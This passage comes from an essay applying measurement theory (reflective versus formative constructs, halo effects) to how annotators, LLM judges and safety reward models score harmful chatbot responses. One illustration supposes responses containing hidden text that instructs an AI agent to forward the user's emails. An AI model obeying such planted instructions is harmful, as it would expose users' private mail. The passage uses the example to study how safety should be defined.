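Stars matter most for screens, but for ratings only the director has a statistically significant effect. Yet each of these three models fitted the data well, because the outcomes in each pair were nearly duplicates, with correlations of at least 0.83. Anything that predicts one of two near-duplicates will predict the other in about the same proportion. When Franke and colleagues put these six outcomes and two measures of home rentals into one model, it fitted very poorly. Bollen is right that a researcher can detect the problem, but only with outcomes that differ enough from one another; a researcher who had only box-office figures would have seen a good fit and no sign of the problem.

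### The case against formative measurement

Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable in his earlier work with Bagozzi, but by 2011 he thought researchers should abandon it. Part of his case is that the weights depend on outcomes, but he also has objections that would hold even if the weights were stable.

One problem with formative models is that a score built from unlike things is ambiguous. Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues, because nobody can tell what a middling answer means. Edwards argues that adding up three separate answers recreates the problem. Knowing the weights doesn't fully solve it, since an indicator's influence on the differences between scores also depends on how much it varies. Suppose that privacy violations occur in 20% of responses, harmful advice in 5% and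 violent content in 1%, all independently. If a count weights the three equally, privacy accounts for 74% of its variance and violence for less than 5%.

Another objection is that the formative equation has no error term for its indicators, so it treats each as measured without error. But people can misreport their parents' income, and an annotator can miss a disclosure and answer "no" to the privacy question. Edwards notes that ignoring such errors biases the weights, as it does in any regression.

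His deepest objection is that indicators can't cause a construct they make up. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, but these indicators are parts of the construct. The disclosure about Helen Marsh is one of the harms that η counts, so it makes little sense to say that it causes the count to be 1.

Edwards proposes several replacements. One keeps the formative structure but applies it to facts about the response rather than to annotators' answers. Several annotators' answers can serve as reflective indicators of whether the response discloses private information, and the disclosure itself then contributes to overall harm. This addresses the objection about error but requires asking the same question more than once. Where the construct is only a label for its combined components, Edwards would drop it and study the components jointly.

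Most writers on the subject now side with the critics, according to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call their paper, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, a minority report. They answer seven common criticisms. Their main objections are that critics often attribute the properties of composites to causal indicators, rely on tautologies, and present difficulties common to all indicators as peculiar to formative ones. A commentary on their paper, *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators* (2017), accepts some of this, including that reflective indicators are also open to interpretational confounding, but calls for more theory to support causal indicators.

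Distinguishing composites from causal indicators weakens some of Edwards's objections. Parts don't cause wholes, which is a good reason not to describe a composite in causal language. But a composite can still be useful, just as a restaurant bill is useful even though the dishes make up the total rather than cause it. The objection applies less to a causal indicator such as a hospital stay, which is clearly distinct from the feeling of ill health that follows it.

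Rhemtulla and colleagues raise an objection that the distinction doesn't answer, because the objection is to causal indicators in particular. They agree that psychologists use reflective models too readily, but they deny that causal indicators measure anything. Reflective indicators identify a construct by triangulation, because it is the one thing that influences all of them. Causal indicators may have nothing in common except an effect, and the researcher needs reflective indicators to find out what that effect is. If the model has those indicators and is correct, removing the causal indicators doesn't change the construct. In the health survey, the two ratings measure the construct, and the hospital stays help to explain it.

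Rhemtulla and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook this because they use the outcomes they want to study in place of the missing reflective indicators. In their example, a researcher measures social interaction by time spent with friends, family, coworkers and online networks, and asks how it affects friendship quality and well-being. To estimate the weights, the researcher has to assume that friendship quality and well-being are related only through social interaction. The construct then becomes whatever those two outcomes share, which may be very different from what people mean by social interaction.

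Composites with fixed weights avoid this difficulty because they are defined without reference to an outcome. Rhemtulla and colleagues add that nobody would say the ingredients "measure" such a score. Giving up that claim matters little to a developer who has written down how harms combine into a verdict. But a developer who learns the weights from an outcome, as is done in some reward models, still faces the full difficulty.

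### When the components do the causing

Both sides in this dispute mostly assume that a single construct affects the outcomes. In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele argues that the components may often affect the outcomes directly. The formative equation doesn't rule this out, since it describes only how the construct relates to its indicators.

VanderWeele's main example is social integration. A study of 76,362 people in the US Nurses' Health Study added up four indicators: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Over about two decades, the most integrated quarter had a 21% lower rate of new coronary heart disease than the least integrated quarter. When the researchers tested each indicator separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, but they found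 no evidence of an association for the other three. If social integration were one thing with one effect on the heart, every indicator with a weight above zero should have shown an association. He cautions that other differences between the people may explain these results, but a single cause seems unlikely.

He still finds such totals meaningful. Comparing people who score 6 with people who score 5 is like running an experiment in which each person in one group receives a combination of components drawn at random from those found among people who score 6, and each person in the other group receives one drawn from those found among people who score 5. If the study has dealt with confounding, the result is a meaningful average, but it depends on which combinations are common. The count of harms works in the same way. If most responses with one harm are privacy violations, the difference in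 complaints between responses that score 1 and responses that score 0 is mostly the effect of privacy violations. In a dataset where violence is the most common harm, it would mostly be the effect of violence.

### Choosing a model, and the cost of choosing wrongly

The best-known criteria for choosing between reflective and formative models are the four in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification* (Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff, 2003). The last column below applies them to an example from Franke and colleagues, in which the amounts of beer, wine and spirits that people drink are indicators of their alcohol consumption.

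| Question | Reflective | Formative | Alcohol consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the causation run? | From construct to indicators | From indicators to construct | An extra glass of wine raises the total |
| Are the indicators interchangeable? | Yes | No | Leaving out wine makes wine drinkers look sober |
| Must they correlate? | Yes | No | Beer drinkers may drink little wine |
| Do they have the same causes and consequences? | Yes | Not necessarily | A tax on beer mainly affects beer |

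The last criterion allows formative indicators to have different consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the proportionality that Franke and colleagues derived. A model in which every effect passes through the construct rules out such differences. Beer, wine and spirits may well affect intoxication in proportion to their alcohol, but for hangovers the difference between light and dark drinks may matter more. Franke and colleagues therefore consider any criteria that ignore the outcomes incomplete.

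Researchers also can't use the criteria to classify a set of indicators until they have defined the construct. Bollen and Ting point out that watching violent television, playing violent games and listening to violent music all add to a child's exposure to media violence, so they are causal indicators of exposure. But the same three habits may be reflective indicators of a taste for violent entertainment.

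In *The Problem of Measurement Model Misspecification in Behavioral and Organizational Research*, MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Jarvis (2005) simulated data from formative constructs and analysed them with reflective models. They report that this misspecification could inflate the estimated relationships between constructs by as much as 400% or deflate them by as much as 80%, depending on whether the misspecified construct was the cause or the outcome.

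A simple case suggests that much of the inflation in these alarming figures is a change of units. Suppose annotators score the severity of three harms, each score has a variance of 1, and each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3. Overall harm is the sum of the three scores, and each additional unit of it leads to one more complaint. Each severity score then has a covariance of 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 with complaints.

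A researcher now fits a reflective model and sets the scale by fixing the first indicator's loading at 1. In this model the trait is only what the three scores share, so its variance is 0.3. To account for a covariance of 1.6, its effect on complaints has to be 1.6/0.3, or about 5.3. That is 433% too high, even though the wrong model can fit these data perfectly.

But a unit of the trait is much larger than a unit of the sum, since their standard deviations are 0.55 and 2.19. A rise of one standard deviation adds 2.92 complaints in the reflective model and 2.19 in the true one, so on this fairer comparison the estimate is only 33% too high. This excess remains because the reflective model treats whatever is specific to each harm as error and corrects for it. With an alpha of 0.56, the correction raises the estimate by a factor of 1/√0.56, or about 1.33.

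*Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications* describes the apparent bias in unstandardised coefficients in simulations of this kind as uninterpretable rather than dire. It also explains that reflective models can magnify correlations between constructs because they correct for unreliability. The magnification grows as alpha falls. If three harms correlated at 0.1, alpha would be only 0.25, and the same mistake would double the standardised estimate.

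## Whether a safe response is a trait or a composite

A developer who fits the wrong measurement model can misjudge how strongly safety relates to other variables. The criteria for choosing between a reflective and a formative model may lead to different choices for the harms in a response, which are the clearest case, for annotators' judgements of those harms, and for language models as a whole.

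### Deleting the diagnosis

Deleting the sentence about Helen Marsh makes the lithium response safer but leaves the quality of its advice about ibuprofen unchanged. By the thought experiment that Bollen and Bauldry recommend, this favours a formative model, because changing one indicator changed the construct.

The experiment doesn't work in the other direction. Heating a room changes the thermometer readings, but an editor can't remove a disclosure by first making the response safer in general. The editor has to change something specific, such as a name, a dose or a threat. Two responses that match in every property relevant to harm, and that reach the same reader in the same circumstances, must be equally safe.

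In *Perspectives on Psychometrics*, Wijsen, van Bork and colleagues (2020) describe composites using what philosophers call supervenience. Two composite scores can differ only if their indicators differ, but different indicators may give the same score. For example, if an editor deletes a response's only harm, a diagnosis, but adds a dangerous dose, a simple count of harms stays at 1.

Supervenience alone doesn't settle whether safety is a trait or a composite. The temperature of a room also can't change unless the motion of its molecules changes, yet temperature causes thermometer readings. The argument works for harms because they are the properties that make a response unsafe, but it would not work for annotators' answers, which are more like thermometer readings.

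Someone who defends a reflective model of the harms has to say whether the deletion changed the underlying trait. If it did, the other harms should have changed too, and if it didn't, the response is as unsafe as before. The lithium response is a weak test because its other two harms are already absent and can't decrease. A better test is a response that discloses a diagnosis and also recommends a dangerous dose. Deleting the diagnosis makes that response safer but leaves the dose just as dangerous.

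Wijsen and colleagues describe another sign of a formative construct. If we know that someone has been under a lot of stress but hasn't married, divorced or moved house, they are more likely to have changed jobs, because something must have caused the stress. The same applies to the three unrelated harms that each occur in 10% of responses. Among responses with at least one harm, 37% contain a privacy violation. The figure rises to 53% among those without harmful advice and falls to 10% among those with it. In a reflective model, once we knew how safe a response was, learning whether it contained harmful advice wouldn't change the probability of a privacy violation.

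### One impression behind every answer

The reflective model is easier to defend when the indicators are annotators' answers, because an annotator's general impression of a response may influence every answer they give about it. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces it to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920 and, quoting Nisbett and Wilson, defines it as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

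Even a modest halo effect can make unrelated harms look like one trait. Suppose the severities of three harms are independent, each with a variance of 1, and an annotator scores each harm at its true severity plus 0.2 times the total severity of all three. The scores for any two harms then correlate at 0.34, and alpha rises from 0 to 0.61. Adding a fourth harm of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because all six correlations would be equal and every tetrad difference would be zero.

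Annotators' answers to one question do depend on the other questions around it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language:

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

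The content of the tweets can't explain why the layout mattered. But these percentages don't establish a halo effect, because they don't show whether the same tweets received both labels.

Correlations between answers are not enough to show a halo effect either, because good qualities often occur together. A well-organised essay is also likely to be well argued. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore measured halo in essay grading after removing what a statistical model predicted from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of each sub-score. For the 12 language models used as graders, the remaining parts of the sub-scores still had average correlations of 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human graders on two sets of English essays, the range was 0.36 to 0.59, and no language model exceeded the more halo-prone of the two people on those essays. However,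 the same people's figures were 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the language models, so the measured size of a halo depends heavily on the method of analysis.

An experiment on the scoring format gives firmer evidence. When six of the cheaper language models scored each aspect of an essay in a separate request instead of all together, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays and graders were the same, so scoring everything together seems to have produced about half of the correlation. The earlier *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found an extreme case in which GPT-4's scores for different attributes of a summary correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores.

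A halo effect is also possible in ratings of chatbot responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models. After each conversation, participants rated seven attributes, including safety, of the opening response they had liked best. They had already judged that response the best overall, which could have influenced all seven ratings. Safety averaged 85.1 out of 100 and creativity 63.7, but this difference doesn't rule out a halo, because each question can have its own intercept.

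Deleting the disclosed diagnosis would directly test for a halo effect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid grader to change its verdict when an edit changes the correct answer, and to keep it otherwise. Deleting the diagnosis changes the correct answer about privacy but not about the advice, so annotators who also rate the advice as better after the deletion are showing a halo effect.

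*A Judge Should Know What Changed* applies this test to judgments of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. People decided which edits mattered. Seven language models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after 31.9% of the relevant ones. All seven were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more forceful. A grader that gives a single verdict can evidently respond to one component of a construct and mostly miss another.

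The deletion test would also reveal the halo in the example with three harms. If an edit lowers the severity of the privacy violation by one unit, the privacy score falls by 1.2 and the other two scores fall by 0.2 each. Because the three scores have equal loadings, an edit that worked through a single trait would have lowered them all by the same amount. These scores fit the basic factor model but not the structural one.

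Even a very strong halo effect would not make the harms reflective. The disclosure causes the annotator's impression, which then causes the answers. The health survey had the same structure, with hospital stays affecting perceived health, which in turn affected two ratings. Psychometricians call this a MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model. The trait in this model is how harmful the response seems to the annotator. A developer may want to measure that to find out what the public will accept, but it is a poor substitute for safety if the impression makes annotators wrong about the ibuprofen.

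### When harms share a cause

Harms can also occur together in the responses themselves. If a user asks for a message that will frighten Helen Marsh into resigning, a language model that complies may well disclose her diagnosis, threaten her and insult her, while one that refuses does none of these. Suppose half of all responses comply, and each harm occurs independently in 60% of those. Across all responses, any two harms correlate at 0.43, and alpha is 0.69. Among the responses that comply, the harms are uncorrelated, as local independence requires. Getting the language model to refuse removes all three harms.

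Compliance therefore behaves like a reflective trait. This is a stronger argument than the halo because it doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes. But compliance isn't the same as safety. In the example, 6.4% of compliant responses contain none of the three harms, and in the lithium case, a refusal would have withheld sound advice that the user was right to want. Compliance explains why the harms occur together, but the harms determine how unsafe a response is. Similarly, having rich parents may improve a person's education, occupation and income, but it isn't the same as socioeconomic status.

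Harms can also correlate because one leads to another. Wijsen and colleagues give depression as an example: insomnia causes fatigue, and fatigue causes poor concentration. They describe a network model in which the disorder consists of symptoms that influence one another, with no need for an underlying trait. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so once it has named Helen Marsh, it may be more likely to reveal other things about her.

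### A trait of the language model

A disposition to refuse harmful requests is a property of a language model, not of a single response. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, consider it a strong candidate for a real trait because an identifiable training process produces it. Evidence that it is a single trait is weak so far. Stewart and colleagues found that one dimension was not enough to explain results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.56 between language models' abilities on two other benchmarks.

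But suppose a single trait ranked three language models on three harms. Each harm occurs in 2% of the first model's responses, 10% of the second's and 30% of the third's, so the rates of the three harms rise together perfectly across the models. Within each model, however, the harms are independent. Pooling equal numbers of responses from all three models would still give a correlation of 0.12 between any two harms.

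A reflective measurement model can therefore be correct for differences between language models but wrong for differences between one language model's responses. General intelligence raises the same problem in psychology. According to Wijsen and colleagues, it seems sensible to say that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, but much less sensible to say that a person's position on that scale caused them to know who wrote the *Iliad*. If everyone else died, there would be no differences between people, but that person could still answer the question.

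Wijsen and colleagues report an argument by Weinberger that if general intelligence has effects in a population, changing it must change how at least some individuals behave. Borsboom replied that a person's position can also change because the rest of the population does. Researchers can at least look for an effect within a single language model by giving it more safety training and checking whether all its harms become rarer. If they do, this would support the idea that the model has a safety trait, but the safety of any one response would still depend on the harms in it.

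### Expected harm and policy compliance

If harms make up the overall safety of a response, a developer still has to define "safety". One option is to call a response unsafe if it can be expected to do harm in the world. Each possible consequence then counts in proportion to its probability and severity. Suppose the developer scores the loss of a job at 50 points, and the disclosure has a 2% chance of getting Helen Marsh fired. The disclosure then contributes 1 point. If the user is a parent at her school, the chance may be 10%, and the same disclosure contributes 5 points.

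On this definition, harm categories are causal indicators. The disclosure and the loss of a job are separate events, so Edwards's objection that parts can't cause a whole doesn't apply. Any harms missing from the form go into the leftover term, δ. A straight sum may be too simple, since a name or a diagnosis alone might do no damage, but as Sühr and colleagues point out, measurement models can include non-linear relationships.

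VanderWeele's concern in *Constructed measures and causal inference* applies because the components of expected harm, rather than expected harm itself, may affect the outcomes. A disclosure can get someone fired, and a wrong dose can poison someone. Expected harm summarizes these consequences, so there is no reason to think that every harm will affect legal complaints and readers' distress in the same proportion.

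The other option is to define an unsafe response as one that breaks a written policy. If the policy prohibits privacy violations, harmful advice and violent content, a response is unsafe when it contains at least one of them. This makes safety a composite with a δ of zero. The lithium response breaks the policy even if nobody who knows Helen Marsh ever reads it. Annotators can still be wrong about whether it discloses a diagnosis, but the correct answers to all three questions fully determine whether it is safe. OpenAI moved towards this definition when it replaced its question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" with narrower ones. A policy that also prohibits "other serious harm" makes safety depend partly on expected harm again, because annotators have to consider consequences to apply that clause.

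The definitions have different implications when a new kind of harm appears. Suppose users start letting AI agents read chatbot responses, and some responses contain hidden text instructing an agent to forward the user's emails.

| View of safety | Before the form covers hidden instructions | After the developer adds a question |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective trait | The existing answers already register much of the danger | The same trait, measured more precisely |
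| Expected harm | The danger is real but is part of δ | The same construct, with a smaller δ |
| Policy compliance | The response is safe if it breaks no existing rule | A different construct, because the policy has changed |

The reflective prediction is hard to believe because a response with hidden instructions could give sound medical advice, name nobody and contain no violence. A careful annotator would then answer "no" to all three original questions.

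If safety is expected harm, adding the question about hidden instructions may also change the other weights. Suppose a privacy violation adds 1 point of harm and a hidden instruction adds 2, and hidden instructions occur in 30% of responses with a privacy violation but only 5% of the rest. A regression that omits hidden instructions will give privacy a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. When the researcher includes them, the weight falls to 1. The old labels were inaccurate estimates of the same expected harm.

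If safety is policy compliance, labels given before a policy change were correct at the time, but they measure compliance with the old policy. A developer who mixes them with new labels will train a reward model on two constructs, and can avoid this only by relabeling the old responses.

Policy compliance is easier to measure than expected harm, and annotators can apply a rule more consistently than they can predict consequences. But measuring compliance doesn't show why the developer should change the policy. For example, hidden instructions were dangerous before any rule prohibited them, and that danger is the reason to add the rule. It therefore seems sensible to label individual responses by compliance and to judge the policy by expected harm.

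### Combining the two models

Annotators' answers can reflect each harm while the harms together make up overall safety. This mixed model has two equations:

x_ij = ν_ij + λ_ij ξ_j + ε_ij

η = τ + Σ γ_j ξ_j + δ

Here ξ_j is the extent to which harm j is actually present in the response, and x_ij is annotator i's answer about it. For yes/no answers, a sigmoid curve replaces the straight line in the first equation. In the second equation, the harms determine η, how unsafe the response is overall. For policy compliance, δ is zero, and a rule such as "unsafe if any harm is present" replaces the sum. Edwards proposed this kind of structure to deal with errors in formative indicators.

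Suppose five annotators answer the three questions about the lithium response. Four say that it violates privacy, and nobody reports harmful advice or violence. If the developer treats all 15 answers as interchangeable, the response looks fairly safe because only 27% of them indicate a problem. In the mixed model, the developer first combines the five answers about privacy and concludes that the response very probably discloses private information, which breaks the policy. The other four annotators' answers can correct the fifth's mistaken "no" on privacy, but the ten correct answers about advice and violence don't cancel out the violation.

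The mixed model also gives sensible results in both thought experiments. Deleting the diagnosis changes the privacy harm, which changes both the answers about privacy and the overall safety of the response. Replacing a careless annotator changes the answers but doesn't make the response safer.

This model assumes that an annotator's errors on different questions are unrelated, but a halo makes them correlated. Researchers can add the annotator's general impression to the model as another influence on all the answers. They would then need more than one set of ratings to separate the effect of that impression from harms that actually occur together. Experiments such as the deletion test would help.

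The model also assumes that there is a fact about whether each harm is present. This is plausible when a response discloses a named person's diagnosis, but less so for "denigrating" or "inappropriate" content. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so their answers measure different constructs under one label. Checking whether each annotator is self-consistent won't reveal this, because each may apply their own meaning reliably.

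Harm categories are often composites too. "Privacy violation" might cover diagnoses, home addresses and passwords, which don't have to occur together. Annotators' answers can still reflect whether a response violates privacy, but only if the annotators agree on what the category includes. An annotator who thinks it covers only addresses and passwords will answer "no" for the lithium response, however carefully they read it.

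## How safety reward models turn judgements into a score

A developer who accepts the mixed model still has to turn annotators' answers into a single number for training. Some safety reward models use one broad question, and annotators weigh the harms themselves when they answer it. Others use many narrow questions and combine the answers with a formula.

### One broad question

In the simplest design, from Anthropic in 2022, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of these harmlessness comparisons and helpfulness comparisons, so one score covered both. Larger reward models predicted both kinds of choice better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with an AI's and used models trained on human comparisons of this kind as a baseline.

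The design is reflective in form, because it assumes each response has one position on a scale and treats each choice as a noisy measurement of the distance between two positions. But to choose between a plan for a bank robbery and a string of insults, a crowdworker must privately weigh different harms against each other. The crowdworkers therefore still form a composite in their heads, and the reward model learns something like an average of their weightings. If one crowdworker thinks disclosing a diagnosis is worse than recommending a wrong dose and another thinks the opposite, training treats their disagreement as noise.

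Bai and colleagues also point out that the conversations got worse because crowdworkers kept choosing the worse response. The resulting data were useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not for teaching good behaviour. A reward model trained on such data may be better at telling dreadful responses from bad ones than at recognising an excellent answer to a dangerous question.

A guard model, a classifier trained to label responses as safe or unsafe, can take the crowdworker's place. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, use one mainly as a filter. They instruct a language model to refuse harmful prompts, keep the responses the guard labels safe, and fine-tune the language model on them. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a safety reward between 0 and 1 derived from the guard, plus a reward for correct formatting. They summarised safety as the average of three harmful-response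 rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. For a small language model, fine-tuning on the filtered responses reduced this average from 48.2% to 29.7%, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 37.0%. The graded reward therefore had no obvious advantage over a yes/no label, though the two training methods differed in many other ways.

If a guard's reward is its probability that a response is safe, the reward measures the guard's confidence, not the severity of the harm. A guard might assign a 99% probability that an insult breaks the policy but only 60% that an ambiguous chemistry answer that could kill someone does, so the insult would get the lower reward. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the same guard filtered the training data and classified responses as harmful in the evaluation, so the results can't reveal a kind of harm that the guard fails to detect.

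### From harm categories to a cost

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed rule for part of the weighing that annotators would otherwise do themselves. Crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 harm categories, including privacy violation and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. They agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

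The safety verdict is a composite with no residual term, since a harm outside the 14 categories can't make an answer unsafe. It also avoids double counting. Hate speech and discrimination correlate at 0.41 in the dataset, but an answer with a slur that belongs to both categories gets the same unsafe verdict as it would if the slur belonged to only one.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used both kinds of judgement to train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. A separate reward model scores helpfulness. Suppose crowdworkers judge response w more harmful than response l. The cost model's loss on this pair is

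−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l).

C is the cost of a response, and s is +1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two amount to comparisons with an imaginary response whose cost is 0, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Suppose the cost model gives the lithium response a cost of 1.5 and the version without the disclosure a cost of −1. Crowdworkers have labeled the first unsafe and the second safe, so both signs are right and the loss is about 0.59. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them, but the safe version now has a cost of 2 and the loss rises to 2.22. The safety labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone would leave undetermined.

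The resulting number combines two constructs. Its sign is meant to show whether a response avoids all 14 listed categories of harm, while its size depends on how harmful crowdworkers found the response compared with others. Three mild harms and one severe harm get the same verdict, so the crowdworkers' unaided ranking determines which gets the worse score.

Dai and colleagues wanted to train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. With no margin, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 would meet the constraint, because they average −0.1. The training objective therefore lets nine safe responses offset a dangerous one, even though the verdict on a single response doesn't let good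 behaviour offset a harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the constraint on the average. HC-RLHF seeks a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

To enforce the constraint, Safe RLHF in effect uses the reward R − λC, where R is helpfulness and C is cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the lithium response has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 1.5, its reward is 0.5 when λ is 1 and −4 when λ is 4. The weight on safety therefore depends on the average cost during training and is not an estimate of how much harm matters compared with help.

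A successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 19 categories and also records severity. It defines minor harm as short-lived and recoverable without outside help, moderate harm as needing professional or government intervention, and severe harm as widespread and long-lasting. However, the data for the paper's cost model contain only comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, so severity can affect the cost only through the comparisons. Severity was also hard to predict. The paper's classifier found 94% of unsafe answers but labelled only 64% of the severe ones as severe.

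Ji, Hong and colleagues report that most of their categories have low or even negative correlations, and they take this as a sign that the categories distinguish different harms. Someone building a reflective scale would see these correlations as a failure. The researchers also found that training with separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness gave better results on both qualities than training with a single overall preference, for all three language models they tried. For one model, human or AI judges preferred the trained version's harmlessness 94.0% of the time with separate rankings and 88.6% with the single preference. But the researchers used Safe RLHF with the separate rankings and ordinary RLHF with the single preference, so the algorithm may explain some of the difference.

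### One judgement per rule

DeepMind asked people narrower questions to train Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats and on financial advice. They showed each participant one rule, asked them to provoke Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. A rule model learned to estimate the probability of a violation from the text of the dialogue and the rule. A separate preference model learned which responses people liked best.

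The researchers compared the specific rules with one general rule against harmful statements. Two people rated each of 1,078 dialogues on every harm rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule. One would expect this difference if people agree more about particular harms than about which harms to consider or how to weigh them.

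Specific rules also made violations easier to learn. After training on the same data, a rule model and a general safety classifier each predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule. On a small test set of about 160 dialogues, the rule model ranked a violating dialogue above a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general classifier.

Yet when participants tried to make Sparrow break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a harm that the specific rules did not cover. All of these harms involved hazardous information or misinformation. If safety means expected harm, these cases belong to the leftover term δ, and a developer who asks only about specific rules cannot notice them.

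Glaese and colleagues combined Sparrow's rule scores in three ways. To choose among candidate responses, they multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule was followed. In reinforcement learning, they added the ordinary mean of these probabilities to the preference score. To predict whether any rule was broken, they took the highest probability of violation.

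These choices matter a great deal. Suppose a response follows every rule with probability 0.99, and a second response is identical except that it follows one rule with probability only 0.01:

| Combination | No likely violation | One near-certain violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Highest probability of violation | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The near-certain violation barely changes the ordinary mean, which Sparrow was trained on. Its influence in practice was greater than this suggests, because the researchers divided the rule score by its standard deviation before adding it to the preference score. If most responses score close to 0.99, a drop of 0.04 is large relative to the standard deviation. But the effect of a violation then depends on how other responses score, and a high enough preference score can outweigh it.

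### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a grader in place of most of the human judgements. Newer designs have since replaced this method, but it remains one of the clearest examples of an explicitly formative safety reward. OpenAI adopted it because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, for example, some favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

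The method starts from two written policies: a content policy that defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy that states whether the language model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy. The researchers broke the desired behaviour into 21 yes/no propositions. Some concern harm, such as whether the response contains disallowed content, but many are about style, such as whether it includes a short apology or judges the user.

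A language model then grades each proposition. Its prompt describes the policies and includes some examples. The probability that the proposition is true is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to answering "yes" and "no". The researchers tuned these prompts against 518 responses that they had labeled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

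The propositions also define five classes of response, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, and rescaling so that the classes add up to 1, gives a probability for each class. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, the 15 relevant propositions and the five classes make 20 features. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, φ_i is a feature and w_i is its weight.

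To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The policy determines how they should rank. For each pair, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Otherwise it grows as the lead shrinks or turns negative.

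Suppose a user asks for a phishing email. The helpfulness model gives 0.5 to a polite refusal, 0.7 to a judgemental refusal and 2.0 to the email itself, which is the reverse of the order the policy requires. The grader is certain which responses contain judgemental language and which contain disallowed content. A weight of −1.2 on judgemental language puts the polite refusal 1 point ahead of the judgemental one, and a weight of −3.5 on disallowed content puts the email another point lower. The totals are then 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

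Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. But the loss uses the same margin of 1 whether the forbidden content is an insult or a recipe for a nerve agent, so the fitted weights rank the responses but give little information about how much worse one is than another.

#### Results against human data

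For the human evaluation, members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. They labelled 283 of the prompts as ones a model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

| Training | Responses that were not unsafe | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

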